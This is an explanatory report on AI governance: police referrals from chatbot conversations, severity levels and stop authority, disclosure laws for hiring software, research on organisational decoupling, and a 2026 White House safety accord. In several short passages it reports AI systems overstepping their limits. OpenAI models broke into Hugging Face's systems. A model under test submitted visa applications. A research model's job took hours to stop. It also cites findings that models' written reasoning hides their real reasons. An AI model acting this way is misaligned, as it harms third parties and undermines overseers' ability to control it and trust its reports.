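In August 2025, OpenAI set out its escalation rules in *Helping people when they need it most*. If its systems detected a user planning to harm others, the conversation went to a small team of reviewers, who could ban the account. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, they could also refer the case to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Even so, many users were furious to learn that the company scanned their conversations, as Al-Sibai reported for the technology site Futurism.

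In February 2026, OpenAI was criticized for not having reported a user to the police before the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company had banned the shooter's account in June 2025, after an automated system flagged it and human reviewers examined it. They had not found "credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI did not tell the police, according to a letter to Canada's AI minister from the company's vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). The shooter had also opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the shooter's name.

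O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a weapon and a date. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account. By April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described a process in which automated systems flag a conversation, trained reviewers read it in context, and a smaller number of serious cases get a deeper investigation using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if the risk to others is imminent and credible. Users can appeal against a ban.

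*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a gentler escalation route for self-harm, in which an adult user nominates a friend or relative, who has to accept the role. If the system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start the conversation. Trained reviewers then look at the case, within an hour if OpenAI meets its target. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up, without any of the chat. The design is sensible because the user chooses the recipient in advance and the message reveals little, but it doesn't help users who never nominated anyone.

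In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) objects to making companies report more users to the police. He argues that this would encourage companies to monitor what people write in private and could subject innocent users to police investigations. He also argues that the same duty would presumably extend to emails and stored documents. He wants companies to publish their escalation standards and the number of referrals they make each year.

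*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) argues for a legal duty to report serious threats. It acknowledges that police may visit people who have broken no law and that these visits can lead to harm, so it proposes that experts screen cases first. It also acknowledges that a duty might not settle cases like Tumbler Ridge, where it isn't clear whether there was a credible threat of imminent harm.

Two referrals by Anthropic show how hard it is for outsiders to judge a company's escalation decisions. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that on a Friday in August, a user told Anthropic's chatbot Claude that he had bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the police the following Tuesday. The man said he had been joking, and by early September the police had not charged him. Six weeks after the first case, a woman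 in Florida told Claude she would shoot up a sheriff's office. Deputies arrested her, and she said she used Claude as a diary. Neither explanation proves that the referral was a mistake. But Anthropic has not published its threshold for referrals, its deadline for making them or who decides, so outsiders can't judge whether waiting from Friday to Tuesday was a failure.

Geist's proposal seems right whether or not legislators adopt a reporting duty. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 and plans its first Community Safety Report for early 2027. A count alone won't settle the argument, because the referrals could have averted attacks or only frightened people who were writing down private thoughts. The company would also have to report how many of the threats were real, as far as the police will say.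 OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* already gives other counts, such as 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026.

### When staff raise a concern

Concern escalation usually starts with a severity level, which determines who must know and how fast. For the hiring assistant, three levels might be enough:

| Level | Example | Recipient and deadline | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ranking puts every applicant over 50 at the bottom | On-call engineer, 30 minutes | Switch off the ranking |
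| 2 | The chat gave 40 applicants the wrong test date | Product manager, same day | Correct the date and contact them |
| 3 | The chat gave one odd but harmless answer | Weekly meeting | Add the case to the tests |

The company should write examples of each severity level before anything goes wrong, because a team facing a missed deadline will find reasons to rate a problem too low. If staff are unsure, they should start with the higher level, which they can lower later.

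Level 1 requires stop authority, the power to switch something off without asking first. Suppose pausing the ranking for two hours costs $2,000 in late shortlists, while a real fault would do $40,000 of harm in that time. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 5%, so an engineer who waits for proof will usually wait too long. Restarting can require agreement from more people.

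The authority also has to work in practice. In September, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop a research model's job, even though someone was already investigating it.

Developers must also report some incidents to the government. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they believe there is an imminent threat of death or injury, according to CalMatters (2025). The text of the act, published by Counsel Stack, lets officials share the reports with other parts of government but requires them to strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The public will get anonymized annual summaries from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. New York and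 Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Escalation depends on staff being willing to report problems. SB 53 bars developers from using a policy or contract to stop employees disclosing a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals such a risk or breach. She can report it to the attorney general, federal authorities, or someone in the company with authority over her or the power to investigate.

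SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell's (2025) *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that late amendments reduced the number who qualify. An engineer who discovers the same danger while fixing the billing system may not qualify. The law also covered few companies at first. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI.

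The act would not cover the hiring assistant's developer, and a biased ranking is not a catastrophic risk. General whistleblower laws may protect an employee who reports unlawful discrimination, but she shouldn't have to consult a lawyer before mentioning a bad error rate. The company can promise in writing not to punish anyone for an honest report, let her report concerns without going through her manager, and give her a reasoned answer by a fixed date.

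### Triggers that are too broad

Suppose the hiring assistant handles 2,000 chats a day, and ten of them are serious. A cautious developer escalates every chat that contains a word such as "disability", "unfair" or "complaint". This catches all ten serious chats and 390 others. The recruiters can read 120 a day. If they read in order of arrival, they will be 1,400 chats behind after five days, and a new case will wait almost 12 working days for an answer, although the policy requires one within a day. If they pick chats at random each day, they will see about three of the ten serious ones on time.

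A narrower trigger might escalate 100 chats, including eight of the serious ones. The recruiters could read all 100 the same day, so eight applicants would get help on time instead of three, although the trigger would miss more of the serious chats.

Overload also makes each review worse. If the recruiters' error rate rises from 2% to 12% as they rush, the threshold in the $100 example rises from 7% to 17%, and the assistant should pass on fewer cases. If there are still too many cases, the recruiters should handle emergencies first, then those where a person would make the most difference, meaning those with the highest (p − r)L − h. The developer can track how often recruiters change the assistant's answers. If they change only 1% of them, the trigger is probably too broad, unless the recruiters have stopped reading properly.

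### Triggers that are too narrow

At Tumbler Ridge, software flagged the account and a person read the messages, but the threshold for telling the police was too high. According to AI CERTs, a training company that cites The Wall Street Journal, nearly a dozen employees had urged OpenAI to tell the police, and senior policy staff overruled them. If this second-hand account is right, concern escalation failed as well as case escalation, since the employees' concerns reached people with authority, who applied the same threshold again. A second opinion from someone outside the policy team might have helped. The choice looks easier in hindsight than it was, though, and nobody has published how many similar accounts led to nothing.

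Legal triggers can also be too narrow. SB 53 did not cover the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, an omission that the act's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). One part of the act's definition of an incident covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and increases catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company can be serious without meeting that standard. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards.

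A well-drafted rule can also fail in practice. OpenAI's rules call for alerting parents when a teenager shows signs of acute distress, but *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report in October that found the alerts had not reached them.

Missed cases are hard to find because they leave no record in the escalation queue. In the hiring example, the narrower trigger leaves two serious chats among 1,900 that no recruiter reads. Someone who checked 100 of these at random each day would have only about a 10% chance of finding one. Staged conversations work faster. The developer can write 50 messages that ought to reach a person, including indirect ones, such as an applicant writing that none of this will matter after Friday. It can send them through the live system at different hours, including weekends, and time how long each takes to reach someone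 who can act.

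## Disclosures to customers and to people affected

Escalation rules are little use to an applicant who doesn't know that software ranked her application or that she can ask for a person. Companies tell people such things in four main kinds of disclosure. For the hiring assistant, they might read like this:

| Disclosure | Audience and timing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction notice | Anyone who uses the chat window, before the first message | "You are chatting with an AI system. Type 'recruiter' to reach a person." |
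| Advance notice | Applicants, before the employer uses the ranking | "We use software to rank applications for this job. Our recruiters read those that score 60 or more." |
| Explanation | Rejected applicants, after the decision | "We did not select you for an interview because the software scored your application 54, below our cut-off of 60. The main reason was that your résumé shows one year of payroll work and the job requires three. Use this link to correct a mistake or ask for a person to review the decision." |
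| Pre-sale information | Employers, before they sign a contract | "Version 3.3 ranks English-language applications for office jobs. In our test, it wrongly rejected 11% of suitable women aged 40 and over. We have not tested it on nurses who trained abroad." |

One can't replace another. An applicant who knows that the chat window is an AI may still assume that a recruiter read her application.

### Interaction notices

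In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has required developers since 2 August 2026 to build in a notice that the user is interacting with AI. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), it is not enough to include a line in the terms and conditions, call the chat window an "assistant", or state generally that the website uses AI. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where people are easily misled, as in health advice or complaints handling.

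Developers may omit the notice if it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI. The Commission reads this exception narrowly, applying it to a coding tool sold only to professional developers but not to a helpdesk chatbot. A chat window open to any job applicant would therefore presumably need a notice.

Article 50 does not cover AI-drafted messages that a staff member has properly reviewed and sent. Two applicants could therefore receive the same AI-written sentence, but only one would get a notice because a recruiter had reviewed the other's message. If the assistant writes to applicants by itself, it must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

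The EU amended the act in July 2026 but did not delay interaction notices. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty to mark their output so that software can detect it. The EU also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems already on the market by then will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them later.

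For now, the AI Act entitles an applicant in Paris to know that the chat window is an AI, but not that software ranked her application, even though the ranking matters far more to her. The duty to disclose AI interactions doesn't cover the hiring assistant's ranking, because it runs in the background and never exchanges messages with applicants. The act also requires telling people when a high-risk system is helping to decide about them, but that duty is among the postponed rules.

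Data protection law fills part of the gap. An Austrian woman was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The right covers automated decisions, so an employer may argue that it doesn't apply when recruiters make the final choice.

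Colorado will require interaction notices from 1 January 2027 under a chatbot law described in the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

### Notices before and after a decision

Colorado's act on automated decisions takes effect on the same day. Employers must give advance notice and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, an explanation. Adverse outcomes include rejections and some cases of worse pay or terms. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, employers can give the advance notice through a prominent public notice, including a link in the application process.

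The explanation takes more work. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would require the employer to state the principal reasons for the decision. Citing "internal standards or policies" would be too vague. If a score was a principal reason, the employer would have to disclose it and identify the data behind it. If the software inferred something, such as an applicant's social background from her address, the employer would have to state the inference too. The employer would also have to describe what people contributed to the decision. In one of the department's examples, an employer explains that the software's score counted as much as the interviewers' scores.

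An employer that can't accurately explain how the software influenced the decision would break the rules. This could be a problem for a product built on a language model, because a model asked why it gave a low score will produce a plausible answer whether or not it is the real reason. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always "A". The models then tended to pick "A" on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. A developer can get better evidence by changing one fact in the application and scoring it again. If removing a career gap raises the score from 54 to 66, the gap was a principal reason for the low score, even if the model's explanation didn't mention it.

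The department revised its draft in October and must adopt final rules by 1 January. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to a requirement to name every source of personal data. He called it infeasible for companies with many suppliers, proposed categories such as "public records" instead, and asked for at least 12 months to comply. Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules. The Chamber's objection has some force for a bank that buys data from several brokers, but less for an employer that ranks people on their own résumés. An applicant also needs to know which data broker made a mistake before she can ask it for a correction. Companies may get some leeway at first, since the attorney general has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

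Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice of AI use in employment decisions, but it is less clear whether job applicants must receive it. The law firm blog Byte Back points out that the text covers recruitment and hiring but requires notice to "an employee" and doesn't expressly mention applicants. Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reads the law as covering applicants too, and employers would be wise to do the same.

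The state proposed detailed rules in May 2026 but withdrew them in June, according to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026). They would have required employers to state:

- the product, its developer and its vendor
- the decision that it influences
- its purpose and the categories of data it collects
- the types of job
- a contact for questions
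- the right to ask for a reasonable accommodation

The duty to give notice still applies without them, and this list is a good starting point for writing a notice. The last item would be especially useful to the applicant who needs extra time on a test.

### What business customers ask for

Employers depend on developers for most of what they have to disclose, so they should ask for that information before they buy a tool. A good first question is whether the vendor can produce the principal reasons behind an individual result. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) warns that if the vendor can't, employers won't be able to use the tool for decisions in Colorado.

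Large customers usually begin with a questionnaire. Many use standard ones, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's, which it based on a 2025 list of 243 controls for AI systems. They typically ask where the data go, whether the developer trains on them, who supplies the language model, how the developer tests for bias, and how soon it reports an incident. A standard questionnaire saves work for both sides, but the answers tend to be general. A developer can answer "Do you test for bias?" with a simple yes, but if the customer asks what share of suitable women over 40 version 3.3 rejected, the developer has to give a number or admit that it has never run the test.

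An answer in a questionnaire may not bind the developer unless the contract includes it. An employer can ask the developer to promise 30 days' notice before changing the language model, to supply reasons for each rejection within a week, and to let the employer run its own tests. But the employer can't pass on all the legal risk. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that Colorado voids contract terms that indemnify a company for its own conduct or shift liability for breaches of the state's discrimination law.

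Customers also ask for certificates from outside bodies. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor from a certification body checks whether the company has a policy, assigned responsibilities, assessments of risks and of effects on people, internal audits and a way of correcting faults. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks.

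A certificate is evidence that these procedures exist and that the company followed them in the cases the auditor sampled. The standard sets no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio. A developer whose product rejected 32% of suitable older women could in principle be certified if it had measured the problem, recorded it and accepted the risk through its own procedure. The certificate may also cover only some of the company's products, so a buyer should read its scope and the accompanying list of controls the company applies. Workday announced in June 2025 that it had met the standard, while the discrimination case against it was under way. Its procedures could be sound even if its software discriminated, so the certificate doesn't settle that case.

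### How people react to disclosure

The best-known experiment on interaction notices, now mainly of historical interest, is *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019). It randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a sales call from a person or a chatbot. When customers weren't told they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. Telling them at the start of the call reduced purchases by 79.7%. Customers who were told were curt and thought the same chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

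The fall was smaller among customers with more experience of AI, so it might well be smaller today. It was also smaller when the disclosure came after the conversation, but Article 50 requires disclosure no later than the first interaction. The experiment measured sales, so it doesn't show whether the customers who hung up would have benefited from buying.

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, found in all 13 experiments that participants trusted people and organisations less if they disclosed using AI in their own work than if they disclosed nothing. For example, students' trust in a professor fell by about 16% when the professor disclosed using AI for grading. The effect persisted when the disclosure was worded differently and when participants were told it was mandatory. But trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI.

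That last finding gives companies a commercial reason to disclose only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose disclosure would cost a company $100,000 in lost business and exposure would cost $250,000. Silence is then cheaper on average unless the chance of exposure is above 40%. Adding a $1 million fine would lower that threshold to 8%. So a company that considers only its profits will often prefer silence unless the law requires disclosure and someone enforces it. A disclosure requirement that applies to all companies also protects honest ones from losing customers to rivals who hide their use of AI.

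Telling people that they are dealing with AI won't necessarily drive everyone away. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with 70,000 job applicants. Of those given a choice between an AI interviewer and a human recruiter, 78% chose the AI. The jobs were in customer service in the Philippines, and people still made the hiring decisions. Applicants might be less keen on software that can reject them.

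A notice may also fail to make people more careful. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. The messages had a label saying that an AI wrote them, a label saying that a human expert did, or no label. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it. The messages shifted opinions by almost ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that shift.

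### When the chatbot is wrong

A company can also be liable for what its chatbot tells customers. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket. In fact, the airline didn't accept claims after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused his claim.

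In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt, a customer, C$812, including interest and fees. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer.

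Air Canada would probably still have lost if the chat window had carried a general warning that AI can make mistakes. The warning would have helped the airline argue that Moffatt shouldn't have relied on the answer. But the tribunal rejected the argument that he should have checked the linked page, because customers shouldn't have to check one part of a company's website against another. With a general warning, customers would have to do exactly that, without being told which answers are doubtful. The warning also wouldn't show that the company took care.

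Warnings about errors can sometimes help a company defend itself in court. In May 2025, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge gave weight to OpenAI's warnings about errors. But the journalist had checked the claim and never believed it, and the claim wasn't about OpenAI's own terms of business, which a customer would expect the company to get right. An explicit refusal of responsibility can protect a company more than a warning does. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), Britain's highest court held that a bank wasn't liable for a careless credit reference because it had given the reference "without responsibility". But that dispute was between businesses, and courts are often less willing to let a company use such a clause against a consumer.

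The developer of the hiring assistant would do better with a specific notice, such as "This chat cannot decide requests for extra time. Only a recruiter can." It should also prevent the assistant from answering such requests, so that applicants who miss the notice are still protected.

### Can people protect themselves?

The usual argument for disclosure is that informed people can look after themselves. They can do that only if they notice the disclosure, understand it, and have an alternative. If 40% of 1,000 applicants notice it, half of those understand it, and 30% of those have an alternative, the disclosure protects only 60 people.

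People often miss disclosures. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 students sign up for a fictitious social network. Of these students, 74% skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child as payment. A short line at the top of a chat window should be harder to miss, but the European Commission worries that people who see too many notices will stop noticing them, which it calls "banner blindness".

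People may not understand a disclosure even when it is plainly worded. "The principal reason was your assessment score" is easy to read, but the applicant still doesn't know what to do next. If she learns that the job required three years of payroll work and the software found only one, she can check whether it overlooked a job on her résumé.

The most serious difficulty is that an applicant who needs work and reads that software will rank her can only accept this or not apply. Colorado's advance notice doesn't come with a right to opt out, and New York City's doesn't guarantee one. From 1 January 2027, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), businesses covered by California's rules must let people opt out of significant automated decisions or appeal to a person who can overturn them. But there is an exception for tools used solely to assess ability to do the job, if they work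 and don't discriminate unlawfully, and many vendors of hiring software will presumably claim it. An explanation after a rejection is more useful to the applicant than advance notice, because she can correct a wrong date or, in Colorado, ask for human review.

Defenders of disclosure reply that it also helps regulators, journalists and courts, even if most applicants ignore it. A single applicant who learns that a career gap lowered her score has no reason to suspect discrimination, but a lawyer who collects 400 such explanations and finds that 290 went to women can start building a discrimination case.

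Mortgage lending provides a good precedent. Since 1975, US law has required lenders to disclose where they make home loans. In 1988, the journalist Bill Dedman used these records in *The Color of Money*, a series in *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, to show that Atlanta's banks lent far more in White neighbourhoods than in Black ones with similar incomes. Borrowers could hardly have discovered this from their own letters from the banks.

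However, Dedman had records covering every lender, while Colorado's explanations go to one person at a time. A journalist would have to find rejected applicants and persuade them to share their letters. The attorney general is better placed, because employers must keep records of their compliance for at least three years.

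## How these tasks become a standard part of product development

A governance task is standard when teams do it for every product without anyone having to argue for it. It then has a named owner, time in the schedule, a required output and a consequence for skipping it. For the hiring assistant's bias test, these might be:

| Part | For the bias test | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | An engineer on the ranking team, with a deputy | Everyone assumes that someone else is testing |
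| Time | Five working days before each release | The test starts the day before launch, and the team postpones it |
| Output | A table of selection and error rates by group | An engineer says the numbers "looked fine" |
| Consequence | The release software blocks any version without a table | The team skips the test whenever it is late |

The consequence is probably the most important part, because people with a deadline drop whatever costs them nothing to drop.

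### Decoupling

A company can write these tasks into its handbook and still release the same products as before. In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organisations adopt formal structures to look legitimate while their daily work stays much the same, which they called decoupling. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) gives the example of school principals who introduce a policy to improve teaching but are rarely in the classroom to see whether anyone follows it.

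Decoupling takes two forms. In the first, the hiring company requires a bias test but half its teams don't run one. In the second, every team runs the test but none ever changes a product because of it, so the test no longer serves its purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), whose work Ali and colleagues draw on, argued that public scrutiny makes this second problem more common. A company looks dishonest if it is caught ignoring its own policy, but diligent if it carefully follows a useless procedure. A law that requires documents could therefore lead companies to run the tests without improving any products. Under New York City's audit law, for example, an employer can publish a low impact ratio and keep using the tool.

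A company can look for decoupling by counting how often a test leads to a change in a launch. Suppose it tested all 40 of its launches last year and changed none of them. If about 5% of launches have a fault that the test should catch, a year with no faulty launches would happen by chance 13% of the time, so one such year is weak evidence. Three such years, with 120 launches, would happen by chance only 0.2% of the time. At that point, either the test is too easy or people are ignoring the results.

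Organisations often don't follow outside auditors' advice. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that the audited organisation did not carry out. The 80% is a share of auditors, not of recommendations.

### What the people who do the work report

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people in 2022, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The interviewees said few coworkers opposed them openly, and they described product teams as friendly and willing but short of time. One summed up the usual answer as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

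The researchers identified three obstacles:

- **Launches:** product managers control the schedule and the money, and often consulted the ethics staff only after a model had been trained.
- **Metrics:** companies reward staff for numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and a harm that someone prevented rarely shows up in them.
- **Reorganisations:** ethics staff relied on personal relationships, which broke whenever managers rearranged the teams. One intern had three bosses in three months.

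A director outside the ethics teams told the researchers that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, and that small teams couldn't keep auditing every product. He said ethical issues rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly and publicly criticized the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

The ethics staff had no formal authority, so they turned to persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams "make a better product". This works when customers also notice the bias as a fault, but it gives a team no reason to fix a ranking that employers like but that wrongly rejects older women. Staff who objected to a launch also took a personal risk. One interviewee left his company because he expected that he would eventually have to become a whistleblower, with no protection.

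The researchers contacted more than 150 people to get these 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Self-selection could skew the sample in either direction, since people with a grievance may be more willing to talk and those with the most to lose may be the most likely to refuse.

In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) asked a similar group of 26 people at eight companies whether their work had become routine. The interviews took place between February and July 2023. Three of the companies had 300 to 3,000 employees, and five had at least 80,000. Where practices had become established, companies had release procedures, documentation requirements, a way to prioritize work, and testing tools shared by several products.

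Many interviewees had no such established process. One had worked on a team with its own engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so the team had to find products to work on. The product teams that agreed to cooperate were often those where somebody happened to care about fairness. This is a poor way to choose which products to test for bias, because the teams least interested in bias may well have the worst problems.

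Ahlawat and colleagues found that even established practices often failed to change products. Ethics staff could get a change made by arguing that a regulator would require it or that it would improve quality, but concerns that fit neither argument tended not to lead to changes. The researchers call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the "minimum viable product" that start-ups release first.

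Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied how people in different jobs work together on fairness, through interviews and design workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. The practitioners spent much of their effort on what the researchers call bridging, such as explaining to a product manager what an error rate for one group means. Those short of resources also "piggybacked" on existing procedures, for example by adding fairness questions to a privacy review. This saves effort because a privacy review already has an owner, a deadline and a required form. But the reviewer may be a lawyer who can't tell a good bias test from a bad one, and the practitioners worried that the tactic compromised their work.

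All of these interviews are at least three years old, and none of the three studies measured products directly. The 2026 review of 161 studies gives a more recent picture, in which governance work has new roles and procedures but low priority. This is roughly what decoupling would look like, but a company building a real practice might also create the jobs first and grant the authority later.

### Law

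Companies make governance tasks standard under four kinds of pressure: laws, voluntary commitments, demands from buyers, and incidents or warnings from staff. Only law can require every competitor to do the same work. It can require a document by a certain date and impose fines on companies that don't have it, but it can't easily make them act on what the document contains. Legislators can also change or repeal these requirements.

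In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Supporters of the delay point out that the technical standards for complying with the act were not ready, so a developer that wrote its technical file without them might have had to rewrite it. Critics, including digital rights groups, reply that companies had known about the duties since 2024, and that the delay leaves applicants and borrowers without protection in the meantime. It also favors companies that did nothing over those that prepared on time.

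Both sides have a point, but the delay may affect companies even after it ends. Suppose the hiring company employed three people to prepare for August 2026. Their manager now has to justify 16 months of salaries for a duty that doesn't yet apply, and she could reasonably expect another postponement. If she moves them to other work, the company will have to start again in 2027 with people who don't know the product.

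Colorado's 2024 AI act went further and would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Most deployers would also have needed a risk management programme and an impact assessment, a written analysis of a system's purpose, data, discrimination risks and safeguards, repeated every year and after any substantial change to the system. The governor signed the act with public reservations about its effect on the industry, and legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 they repealed it and passed the narrower law based on notices, explanations and human review.

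Supporters of the repeal argued that the duties were vague and expensive, especially for smaller companies that only buy AI tools, and would have driven technology businesses out of the state. Critics argued that a notice tells a person about a decision without making the decision any fairer. A company can send every notice in the new law without having tested for bias. The impact assessment was the part of the 2024 act most likely to make governance work standard, because deployers had to produce one by a set date and a regulator could ask to see it. But companies could have filled in the assessments mechanically, and since none ever fell due, nobody knows how many would have led to a change.

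Employers and vendors can face discrimination claims under older laws that don't mention AI, as Workday's case shows. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a company that expects never to be sued has little reason to schedule a test.

### Voluntary commitments and the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a two-page White House accord on "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

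- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the response

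The accord carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and argued that the companies would police each other because, he said, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He is partly right, since a scandal can drive away an AI company's customers and investors. But a company bears only part of the harm from a disaster, and competitors usually can't see inside its training runs. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that when Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of the models, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which takes action against companies that deceive consumers.

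Some of the steps were already company practice, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The internal checking team may be new for at least one of the six signatories. All six were among the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored, and seven of the twelve got zero on internal audit, so at least one signatory had made no written commitment to it.

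The signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into law later. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start. Critics such as Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

#### What has happened since

The government's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began by telling AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour, *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports. This came after a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. At a meeting on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with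 a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of its vice chairs will build a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches and hacks. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

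| By the end of | Each company is to |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety |
| December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for its technical controls |
| January 2027 | Apply minimum internal standards to those controls |
| January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

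The companies now have an output and a date for each step, which is more than most voluntary commitments offer. But the auditors have no deadline to finish, and the companies promised only to "aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House wording reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The dates are also in an odd order, because each company is to hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to check. The auditor could use the month to learn the systems, but a company might also ask it to help write the standards. Desai (2026) warns against this in *Schellman CEO*, because a firm that helped design controls can't assess them objectively. She points out that the signatories never defined who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies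 could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them, but anyone can read the accord and confirm that these definitions are missing.

A voluntary commitment can become enforceable if a company repeats it in a document that the law covers. California, for example, can fine a large developer that violates its own safety framework.

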